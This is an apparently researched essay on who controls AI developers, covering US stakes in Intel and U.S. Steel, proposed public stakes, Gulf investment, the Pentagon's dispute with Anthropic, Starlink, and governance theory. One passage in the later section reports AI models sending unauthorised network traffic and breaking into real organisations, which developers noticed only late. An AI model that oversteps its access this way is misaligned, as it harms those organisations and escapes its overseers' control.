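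In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already promised. The deal covers 433.3 million shares, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025). More than a third of them are held in escrow until Intel receives money from a military chip programme. NDTV Profit's *Intel CEO Meets With Trump, Who Hails Gain In US Chipmaker Stake* reports that the government therefore held only about 5.5% of the company in January 2026.

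The government gets no seat on Intel's board and no special rights to information. It must vote as the board recommends, except on a few matters, such as a proposal that would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. Its shares therefore strengthen Intel's management. If every shareholder voted, opponents of the board would need about 53% of the other votes to win while the government held 5.5% of the shares, and 55.5% once it held 9.9%.

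The deal's warrant restricts Intel much more than the government's votes do. If Intel's stake in its foundry business, which manufactures chips, falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy up to 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size* reports that by July 2026 the Commerce Department valued its Intel stake at $42 billion, which implies a price of about $97 a share. At that price the government would gain roughly $18.5 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. Intel can still sell the business, but the warrant gives it a strong reason not to. A government could ask an AI developer to accept a similar penalty for moving its main data centres abroad.

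The government also had leverage over Intel before it owned any shares. Earlier that August, President Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. According to court papers described in Stan (2026), *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, a Commerce Department lawyer then warned Intel's finance chief not to mistake the offer for a negotiation, and said that rejecting it would have consequences the lawyer could not predict. Intel's directors found the terms unattractive, according to their minutes, but approved the deal two days later.

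An Intel shareholder is suing the directors for giving in to what he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers argue that the board negotiated and got the grants paid immediately. A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026. If the court papers are accurate, the government already had power over Intel before it owned any of these shares, and used that power to get them.

At U.S. Steel, the government has vetoes but no financial stake. It received a golden share in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. According to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, the government can veto reducing the promised $11 billion investment, moving the headquarters, sending jobs abroad, buying competitors, and closing or idling plants. It can also appoint one independent director.

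Three months later, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which had about 800 workers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that Trump would use the golden share, and U.S. Steel reversed its decision on 19 September. *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that the White House claimed credit but U.S. Steel would not discuss the matter. The Harvard comment claims that the 800 workers would have lost their jobs, but Associated Press reports that the company had promised no layoffs.

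The threat kept slabs going to Granite City, but the government could not use the veto to restart the blast furnaces that U.S. Steel had already shut down there. Protection for the plant expires in 2027 and for the company's other plants in 2035, though the golden share itself has no end date. When a reporter asked Lutnick in June 2026 whether the government had used the share, he answered "a little bit" and called the approach "noses in, fingers out", according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. He and the company's chief executive settle problems by phone, so outsiders will rarely learn what the veto has changed.

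| | Intel | U.S. Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | 9.9% agreed, about 5.5% held in January 2026 | None |
| Votes | Must follow the board, with a few exceptions | Vetoes over named decisions |
| Directors | None | One |
| Strongest restriction | Cheap shares for the government if Intel gives up most of its foundry business | Veto over closing or idling plants |
| Known use | None | A threat in September 2025, after which the company backed down |

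A golden share in an AI developer could give the government a veto over releasing a model or transferring it to another country. But the government got its golden share in U.S. Steel because a foreign takeover of the company needed its approval. No foreign buyer is known to be trying to acquire OpenAI or Anthropic, so the government would need the developer's consent or a new law to get a golden share in either.

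### Public stakes in AI developers

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund as a one-time tax, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Shortly before, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* described a plan that would give the government voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. Sanders wants the government to use these powers to stop decisions that could harm the public.

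OpenAI prefers a voluntary scheme. The Next Web reports that Sam Altman first suggested government stakes to the Trump administration in early 2025. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5%, according to *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*. That would be worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Later that month, Fortune (2026) noted that the White House had not explained how large the stakes would be or how it would use them.

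If Anthropic doubled its share count by giving the government 13.07 billion new Class A shares, the government would own half the company but have only about 32% of the general vote. It would hold 64% of Class A, but the founders' special share would still carry 50.1% of that vote. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the directors, so without special rights the government would get no board seats, whether it owned 5% or 50%.

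The board seats are therefore the important part of Sanders's plan. With half the directors, the government could block anything that needed the board's approval, but it would need at least one other director's vote to order a system's release or withdrawal.

In *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation. The publisher Steve Forbes objected that the government would be regulating companies it partly owned, which is a real problem. If the government owned half of a developer worth $1.1 trillion, a safety rule that lowered the developer's value by 2% would cost the public fund $11 billion. Officials might accept that loss to prevent a disaster, but they would have a new reason to hope the rule was unnecessary.

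### Gulf investors and the limits on foreign money

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund owns, put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026 and ended up with shares in SpaceX.

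None of these investors has publicly claimed a board seat at any of the three developers or a veto over their releases, though private agreements may contain other rights. Ordinary shares would give them little say, because holders of special shares control all three developers.

Anthropic used to be more selective about foreign money. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, CNBC reported. But an Abu Dhabi fund bought about $500 million of the shares. In July 2025, WIRED published a message from Dario Amodei telling staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf.

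Amodei's main reason for seeking money from the Gulf was that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He was unhappy that the investment would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business. He wanted the investors to get only a financial return. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf, because a government could use or seize computers on its territory.

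He also recognised that an investor with no formal rights could still have influence. If a fund might invest billions in the next round, the company will find it harder to refuse the fund's requests for favours. His approach was to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for more. In February 2026 MGX helped to lead a $30 billion funding round. Anthropic's stock market listing has since made it easier for the company to turn down any single fund.

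American law also encourages foreign funds to invest without asking for a say. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign takeovers, including Nippon Steel's. Since 2020 it has also been able to review small investments in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do so if the investor gets any of the following:

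- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone for either
- a part in important decisions about the technology or data, other than by voting shares.

These rules have no minimum percentage. A fund that owns 1% of a leading AI developer and has an observer on the developer's board would probably fall under them, but a fund with 5% and only ordinary voting shares probably wouldn't. CFIUS can approve the investment, demand changes or refer it to the president, who can block it. A fund that is at least 49% owned by a foreign government must generally notify CFIUS before it takes 25% or more of the votes in such a company.

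Companies sometimes remove an investor's rights so that a deal can pass this review. When G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, invested in the American chipmaker Cerebras, the two companies changed the deal so that G42's shares carried no votes. CFIUS cleared it in March 2025.

The rules protect American technology from foreign governments, but they also give a foreign investor who worries about a dangerous release a reason not to ask about it. A foreign fund that wanted to see a model's test results before release might be asking for technical information, which could bring its investment under review. A fund that asks only for the financial accounts avoids this risk.

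### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, owned no part of Anthropic. In July 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the company, and similar contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's Claude was already running on some classified networks. American forces reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

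That month Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. It refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, or for mass surveillance of people in the United States.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop the exceptions. He threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to make it cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He formally issued it on 3 March under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*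 (2026).

The Pentagon's influence as a customer came mostly from its power over other customers. Its own $200 million contract was worth just over one day of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. But the designation also let the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. An aircraft maker whose engineers use Claude on both civilian and military planes may find it simpler to drop Claude than to keep two systems. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed the amount.

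Anthropic sued in two courts in March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation that month and struck it down in August. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explain how the courts reached different results from the same facts.

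| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have bad intentions? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The majority in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The judges accepted that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. They also ruled that Hegseth's failure to give Anthropic the required notice made no difference. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law required malicious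 intent too.

The government first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude on military systems, but later abandoned that argument. The majority still found that Anthropic could influence Claude because it had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. By that reasoning, almost any AI developer that disagreed with the Pentagon about how to use its model could be a supply-chain risk.

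On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, denying that the case raised legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

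### What other developers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth moved against Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but claimed to have kept limits much like Anthropic's. OpenAI would run the models in its own cloud with its own safeguards, and its staff would help oversee them. After criticism, the company amended the contract in early March to bar intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

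xAI accepted all lawful uses in classified work. In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly included a statement that its AI should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it also reportedly denied Google any right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

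These terms can lead to different results. Suppose an agency buys the location records of ten million Americans from a data broker and wants a model to build a profile of each person. If the purchase is lawful, a contract for "any lawful use" permits the work. Anthropic's exception would forbid it. OpenAI's amended terms seem to forbid it too, unless the agency can argue that it did not intend surveillance. Google might object, but under its contract as reported, it could not stop a lawful project.

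OpenAI's technical control may matter more than the wording of its contract. If the model runs on OpenAI's machines and refuses to build the profiles, the agency has to ask OpenAI for a change, and OpenAI learns what the agency is trying to do. If a model runs entirely on the military's own computers, the developer has little besides a contract and whatever behavior it trained into the model.

### Who should set limits on military use?

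The Pentagon argues that voters choose the government, Congress makes the laws, and commanders answer for what they do, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could add its own exceptions, a commander might have to remember which of a dozen models would help with which task. Pentagon officials also pointed out that the law already restricts surveillance and that military policy requires human judgement over the use of force, so they saw no need for a company to add its own restrictions.

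Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The appeals court later read the record differently. He argued that today's AI models are too unreliable to run weapons without human control, and that surveillance law does not yet account for what they can do. Agencies can buy large amounts of personal data without a warrant, and AI can easily combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He also noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one rested on Claude being a danger to security and the other on Claude being essential to it.

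The dispute is partly about timing. A company that withdraws its product during a battle puts soldiers in danger, and no army could sensibly depend on it. But a company that states before signing what it won't sell gives the army time to look for another supplier. Anthropic had disclosed its restrictions before 2026, and the Pentagon had three other developers under contract, so it could have let Anthropic's contract end and bought from them. The government's best reply is that ending that contract would not have removed Claude from other contractors' products.

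The argument that the law already forbids the worst uses can also be used against both sides. The Pentagon would lose little by accepting exceptions for things it would never do, and Anthropic had little reason to insist on the exceptions if they merely repeated the law. Both sides presumably fought because they expected cases that the law leaves open, or thought the law might change.

### Starlink in Ukraine

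SpaceX has had more direct control over a war than any AI developer is known to have had. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, it switched on its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine. Ukraine's army soon relied on it to communicate, operate drones and direct artillery. Several governments, private donors and SpaceX paid for the terminals and the service.

In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused because he feared the attack would start a wider war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched the service off, then corrected himself, saying it had never been on in Crimea. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage later in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Kherson. Troops lost contact with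 their drones, and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Those who paid for Starlink had little say over any of this. Poland spends about $50 million a year on the service for Ukraine. When its foreign minister suggested in March 2025 that Poland might need another supplier, Musk replied that it paid only a small part of the cost and that Starlink had no substitute. He also promised never to switch off Ukraine's terminals.

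The Pentagon gained more control by negotiating for it. In June 2023 it agreed to buy service for Ukraine that included 400 to 500 new terminals. According to the New York Times, the Pentagon could decide where in Ukraine those terminals would work, so a Ukrainian unit using one no longer depended on Musk's judgement about escalation. But Ukraine had more than 42,000 terminals by then, so the deal covered only about 1% of them. The US military has also bought Starshield, a version of the service that SpaceX built for governments.

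SpaceX still makes the decisions about the other terminals. In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, it blocked every terminal in the country that Ukraine had not registered, to stop Russian troops from using Starlink. This helped Ukraine, but SpaceX could have refused, as it had over Crimea.

Anthropic had less power over the Pentagon's use of Claude than Elon Musk's SpaceX has over Ukraine's use of its satellite network. SpaceX can cut off a Ukrainian unit's connection in minutes, but the US government conceded in court that Anthropic could not manipulate Claude once it was on military systems. The Pentagon still punished Anthropic and kept buying from SpaceX. One likely reason is that it had three other AI developers to choose from, including Musk's xAI, but no other satellite network that could do the same job.

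## Who ought to have a say?

Pentagon officials who objected that nobody had elected Dario Amodei were making a moral claim as well as a legal one. A contract or a law can settle who decides how people use an AI system, but not who ought to decide. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about who ought to have a say in decisions, mostly those of ordinary companies and governments.

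### The case for shareholders

In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) gave the best-known argument for putting shareholders first. He argued that executives work for a company's owners and should run it as the owners want, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who gives up profit for a social cause is, he argued, spending other people's money. By this reasoning, if the head of an AI company delays a model to protect the public and the delay costs $5 billion, he has in effect taxed the shareholders that amount and chosen how to spend it. Friedman thought only governments should tax and spend in this way, because elections, legislatures and courts control them.

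He expected people to reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for legislation. He answered that such people had failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and were trying to get their way undemocratically. He would presumably have said the same to anyone who wants AI developers to hold back because Congress hasn't acted.

Friedman's argument allows some developers to put caution ahead of profit. He accepted that people may found a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital, and that its managers should then serve that purpose. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that it might act against their financial interests, so they can hardly object that a delay costs them money without their consent. An executive whose company gave no such warning is more open to that objection.

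Friedman assumed that shareholders own the company. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel later argued that shareholders should have the votes because they have the best incentive to choose well. Staff receive agreed wages and lenders receive agreed interest, while shareholders get whatever is left, so shareholders gain or lose most from each decision.

But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a developer worth $1.1 trillion can release a model that has a 99% chance of earning it $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. On average, the release earns shareholders $49.5 billion and costs them $11 billion, so they should want it. Society loses about $50 billion on average, because other people bear most of the damage. A defender of shareholders can reply that the law should make the company pay for the risk in advance, through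 a tax or compulsory insurance, and then let shareholders decide. But no insurer could pay out $10 trillion, and officials would have to base the tax on a risk that even the developer can't measure well.

### Shareholders who care about more than money

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree with Friedman that many companies should serve their shareholders, but think he took too narrow a view of what shareholders want. People who pay extra for fair-trade coffee have moral concerns, and they keep them when they buy shares.

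Friedman's followers would let companies make the money and let shareholders give it to good causes. That works if a donation can undo the harm a company does for about what it would cost the company to avoid it. Hart and Zingales give the counterexample of Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. A shareholder worried about mass killings may achieve less by donating her dividends to gun control than Walmart would by not selling the magazines. An AI model that anyone can download is a more extreme case, since no donation will get the copies back.

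In their model, a shareholder votes for the cautious option if

λ > profit lost ÷ harm avoided

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on harm to others. If a delay would cost the company $20 billion and spare everyone else $60 billion of harm, she votes for it if her λ is above one-third. The delay passes if more than half of the votes belong to people like her. This is far more demanding than the later model by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, because here a woman who owns a millionth of the company feels responsible for only a millionth of the harm.

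Competition can turn shareholders against a delay. If a rival would win the delayed AI system's customers and cause $50 billion of the harm anyway, the delay prevents only $10 billion of harm at a cost of $20 billion, and no shareholder in the theoretical model would vote for it. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway, and leave the question open. AI developers who say they can't slow down alone are making a version of that excuse.

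Managers may pursue their own interests and call it ethics, so Hart and Zingales would poll shareholders or have them vote on proposals that holders of perhaps 5% of the shares support. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* argues that this has no downside for selfish shareholders because they can vote the proposals down, though they can't do so if they are a minority. Friedman had already objected that activist shareholders who win such votes make the others pay for causes they don't support. Hart and Zingales also concede that shareholders' moral views may differ so much that maximising market value works better in practice.

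In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), Hart and Zingales observe that shareholders increasingly press companies to do things that may lower their market value. None of the AI proposals at Microsoft got even 14% of the vote in 2025, which suggests that support for such demands is limited. But those votes may be poor evidence of what savers want. Households owned 80% of listed American shares when Friedman wrote, but by 2017 they owned 27% and institutions owned 60%. Hart and Zingales think many fund managers wrongly believe that the law requires them to consider only returns.

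Even if shareholder voting worked perfectly, the people a company harms would have no vote unless they owned shares. They would have to rely on the goodwill of shareholders, who are much richer than average. The wealthiest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares.

### Stakeholders, and managers who answer to nobody

R. Edward Freeman's stakeholder theory, set out in a 1984 book on management, defines a stakeholder as anyone who "can affect or is affected by the achievement of an organization's purpose". For an AI developer, that includes staff, customers, cloud suppliers, writers whose work it used for training, and strangers whom its models could hurt. Freeman's advice was partly practical, because a manager who attends only to shareholders will overlook other groups that can ruin the company. At OpenAI in 2023, for example, most of the staff threatened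 to quit after the directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, share the concern for stakeholders but think this approach would hurt them. Its supporters generally let corporate leaders decide which groups count and how to trade off their interests. If a release would help ten million customers and endanger a thousand strangers, the directors can defend either choice by pointing to one group or the other. This makes it harder for shareholders to hold the directors to account, and no other group gains the power to do so.

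Bebchuk and Tallarita also looked at what corporate leaders do with this freedom. Most American states passed laws in the 1980s and 1990s that let directors weigh the interests of employees, suppliers and communities when selling a company. With Kobi Kastiel, the two studied more than 100 such sales. Corporate leaders bargained for better terms for shareholders and themselves, but generally not for anyone else. Bebchuk and Tallarita expect promises to stakeholders to do further damage by making legislators think new laws are unnecessary.

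The economist Colin Mayer replied that they had asked which arrangement is most profitable instead of which is best for society. They answered that they were also asking which is best for society, and that laws and taxes protect people better than directors' goodwill. The legal scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout offer a better reply. They see directors as mediators among the groups that contribute to the company. If workers and suppliers expect shareholders to take everything, they will contribute less.

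The study of company sales applies only partly to the leading AI developers. The directors in it owed their seats to shareholders. OpenAI's directors and most of Anthropic's don't, so they have less reason to favour investors. But the objection about accountability is stronger for these directors, because neither outside investors nor the public can remove the people who appoint them. Fried and Reiter start from the same problem when they argue that mission guardians may go too far because they don't share in the losses.

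### Everyone whom a decision affects

Roman law had a maxim that what touches all should have the approval of all. Political theorists call the modern version the all-affected principle, under which people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition that democracy exists so that people aren't at the mercy of forces they can't control. On this view, someone who has never bought a share or used a chatbot may still have a claim to influence an AI release that could put them out of work.

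The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply, because it is hard to decide who is affected. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that this depends on the outcome, which depends on who votes. Imagine a vote on which languages a new medical model will support. If only English speakers vote and they choose English alone, the model won't reach people in rural Peru, so they seem unaffected. But if they had voted, the model might have supported Spanish too. Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect, which means giving nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

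Critics say this proves the principle is useless, but Goodin accepted it as the ideal. He later argued in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that an ideal democracy would let everyone vote but restrict what they may vote on. Everyone in the world might then have a claim to vote on whether to release a model that could help start a pandemic, but presumably not on what one woman may ask a chatbot about her marriage.

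Another answer is to give more votes to people with more at stake. Angell and Huseby compare several ways of doing this in *The All Affected Principle*. In one, a person's votes on each decision are proportional to how much it affects her, so a translator who may lose her living could have 20 votes on a translation model, while a tourist who occasionally uses it could have one. Somebody would have to measure those effects, and the developer would have most of the data. In another, which Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed, everyone gets the same total voting power and decides how to divide it among decisions. The translator might use most of hers on the translation model and have little left for a vote on military AI. Nobody has to measure effects under this scheme, but people can use their votes sensibly only if they know which decisions matter to them.

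A narrower principle gives a vote only to people who must obey a decision. It explains why citizens vote on their own country's laws, but it fits AI releases poorly, because a developer's decision can harm strangers without requiring them to do anything.

Countries let neighbours vote together partly because neighbours affect one another most. An AI model reaches users on every continent within hours. A woman in Kenya has no vote for the American Congress, and her own government can at most block the service at home, which won't protect her if a criminal elsewhere uses the model to attack her bank. A treaty could give her government a vote, as Intelsat's treaty did for its members. The all-affected principle would not necessarily make developers more cautious, because patients waiting for a treatment that AI might help discover are also affected, and they may want the model released quickly.

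### Developers, deployers or several bodies at once

In debates specific to AI, people have argued for basing authority on who knows most, who is accountable for the results, or who is likely to catch a mistake. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, contrasts authority based on knowledge with authority based on accountability.

The case for developers is that they test a model before anyone else and may notice a dangerous ability that a customer would never find. Wang attributes this position to Amodei, who argued in a June 2026 essay for testing the most capable models and for blocking or reversing the release of any that fall short. But a government could do the blocking, so this is an odd way to claim final authority for developers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a better example of the position, because it leaves the decision to Anthropic's own leaders.

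Developers don't always know what their systems are doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand it until an audit in July. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search about 141,000 test transcripts. Outsiders would probably have noticed even less. Knowing about a danger first is a good reason to let developers stop a release, but not to let them overrule somebody else who wants to stop it.

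Wang would give the final say over particular uses to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and is accountable for what happens. Suppose a hospital's AI agent is about to send a patient's files to an outside laboratory. The developer can train the model to be careful with medical records, but it can't know whether the hospital has approved that laboratory or whether the patient agreed. The hospital knows both, and a regulator will question it if the transfer was wrong. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

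The Pentagon made much the same argument about Claude, since commanders, not Anthropic, answer for military operations. But the people harmed by a decision may be outside the organisation that answers for it. The hospital might pay a fine while the patient's diagnosis stays on the internet for good, and people under surveillance have even less say over the agency that watches them. So the argument supports letting a hospital refuse an action that the developer would allow, but not letting it insist on one that the developer forbids.

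Wang accepts that developers should decide whether to release a dangerous ability at all, and would require both sides to agree when a general danger and a local one are both serious. Wang also admits to being close to the product side of the debate, having worked on a system the paper recommends for recording and approving AI agents' actions.

If two parties should each be able to refuse, there may be a case for letting more parties refuse too. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare a good decision process to a rocket launch, where the controller asks every station in turn and any one of them can stop the countdown by saying "no-go", without having to win an argument first.

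Letting any one of several bodies veto a model stops more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose three bodies each catch half of all dangerous models and wrongly refuse one safe model in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one refusal is enough to block a model, together they will block 87.5% of dangerous models and about 27% of safe ones. If blocking a model takes two refusals, they will block only about 3% of safe models, but also only 50% of dangerous ones, the same as one body alone. Single vetoes therefore make sense where a mistake would be catastrophic and permanent, but they block too many safe models to be suitable for routine updates.

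If all three bodies rely on the developer's test results, a hidden flaw in those results would mislead them all. Each may also approve a doubtful model because it expects the others to be strict. Rosenbacke and colleagues call for named decision-makers and recorded objections, which would make it harder for a body to rely on the others in this way. An outside supervisor would see who objected but the public would not, so that junior staff could object safely. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers only to publish who holds which powers. An outsider's right to stop a decision would come later, first by contract and then by law.

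### Asking the public

Developers have also tried asking ordinary people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. A constitution here is a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so most people voted on only a small part of the list. Software called Polis grouped people who voted alike and identified statements with support in every group, which kept the larger group from outvoting the smaller one.

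About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Researchers trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

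Anthropic did not put that model on sale, but it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3, a model released in March 2024. The public therefore changed a deployed model, though only slightly and only because Anthropic chose to allow it. Anthropic's staff wrote the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

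In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to decide how AI should behave, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winning team had more than 1,500 Americans develop guidelines for how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the resulting guidelines, including at least 70% of both Democrats and Republicans. Another team asked 500 Americans which values should guide a chatbot's answers on divisive subjects such as abortion, and 89% thought the outcome was fair, even if others had preferred a different value to theirs.

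No change to a deployed OpenAI model is known to have come directly from these grants, but OpenAI set up a team to continue the work. In August 2025 the company reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people in several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It then adopted some of the changes they favoured, postponed others and rejected a few.

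Microsoft's AI division used a more traditional method in September 2026. It published a draft code of conduct for its models and gave the public six weeks to comment. The draft forbids models to resist shutdown, exceed their authority, adopt goals nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from auditors. Anyone could respond, which is more open than a survey, but the people who comment are rarely typical of the public. Microsoft also decides what to do with their comments.

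| Experiment | Who took part | Known effect on deployed models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | One principle added for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams, some with over 1,000 participants | None known |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Some changes to the rules its models should follow |
| Microsoft's draft code, 2026 | Anyone who wished to comment | None known |

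In every case the company chose the question and kept the final decision, so participants could only advise. They discussed how a model should answer people, which is easier to ask about than whether to release it, sell it to an army or withdraw it. Juries decide difficult technical cases after hearing experts, which weakens one defence of limiting the public's role, that the public knows its own values but not the technology. The people in these experiments also agreed with each other more than one would expect from American politics.

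Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to consulting the public than money or time. The team that worked on medical advice and wars found that it could consult 1,500 people in two weeks for about $10,000, so a developer that announced a model a month before releasing it could easily do the same. But people asked whether a model is too dangerous to release would need to see its test results, and 1,500 people can't keep a new hacking method secret. A panel of 20, chosen at random and sworn to confidentiality, probably could, but no leading developer is known to have given such a panel the power to delay a release.
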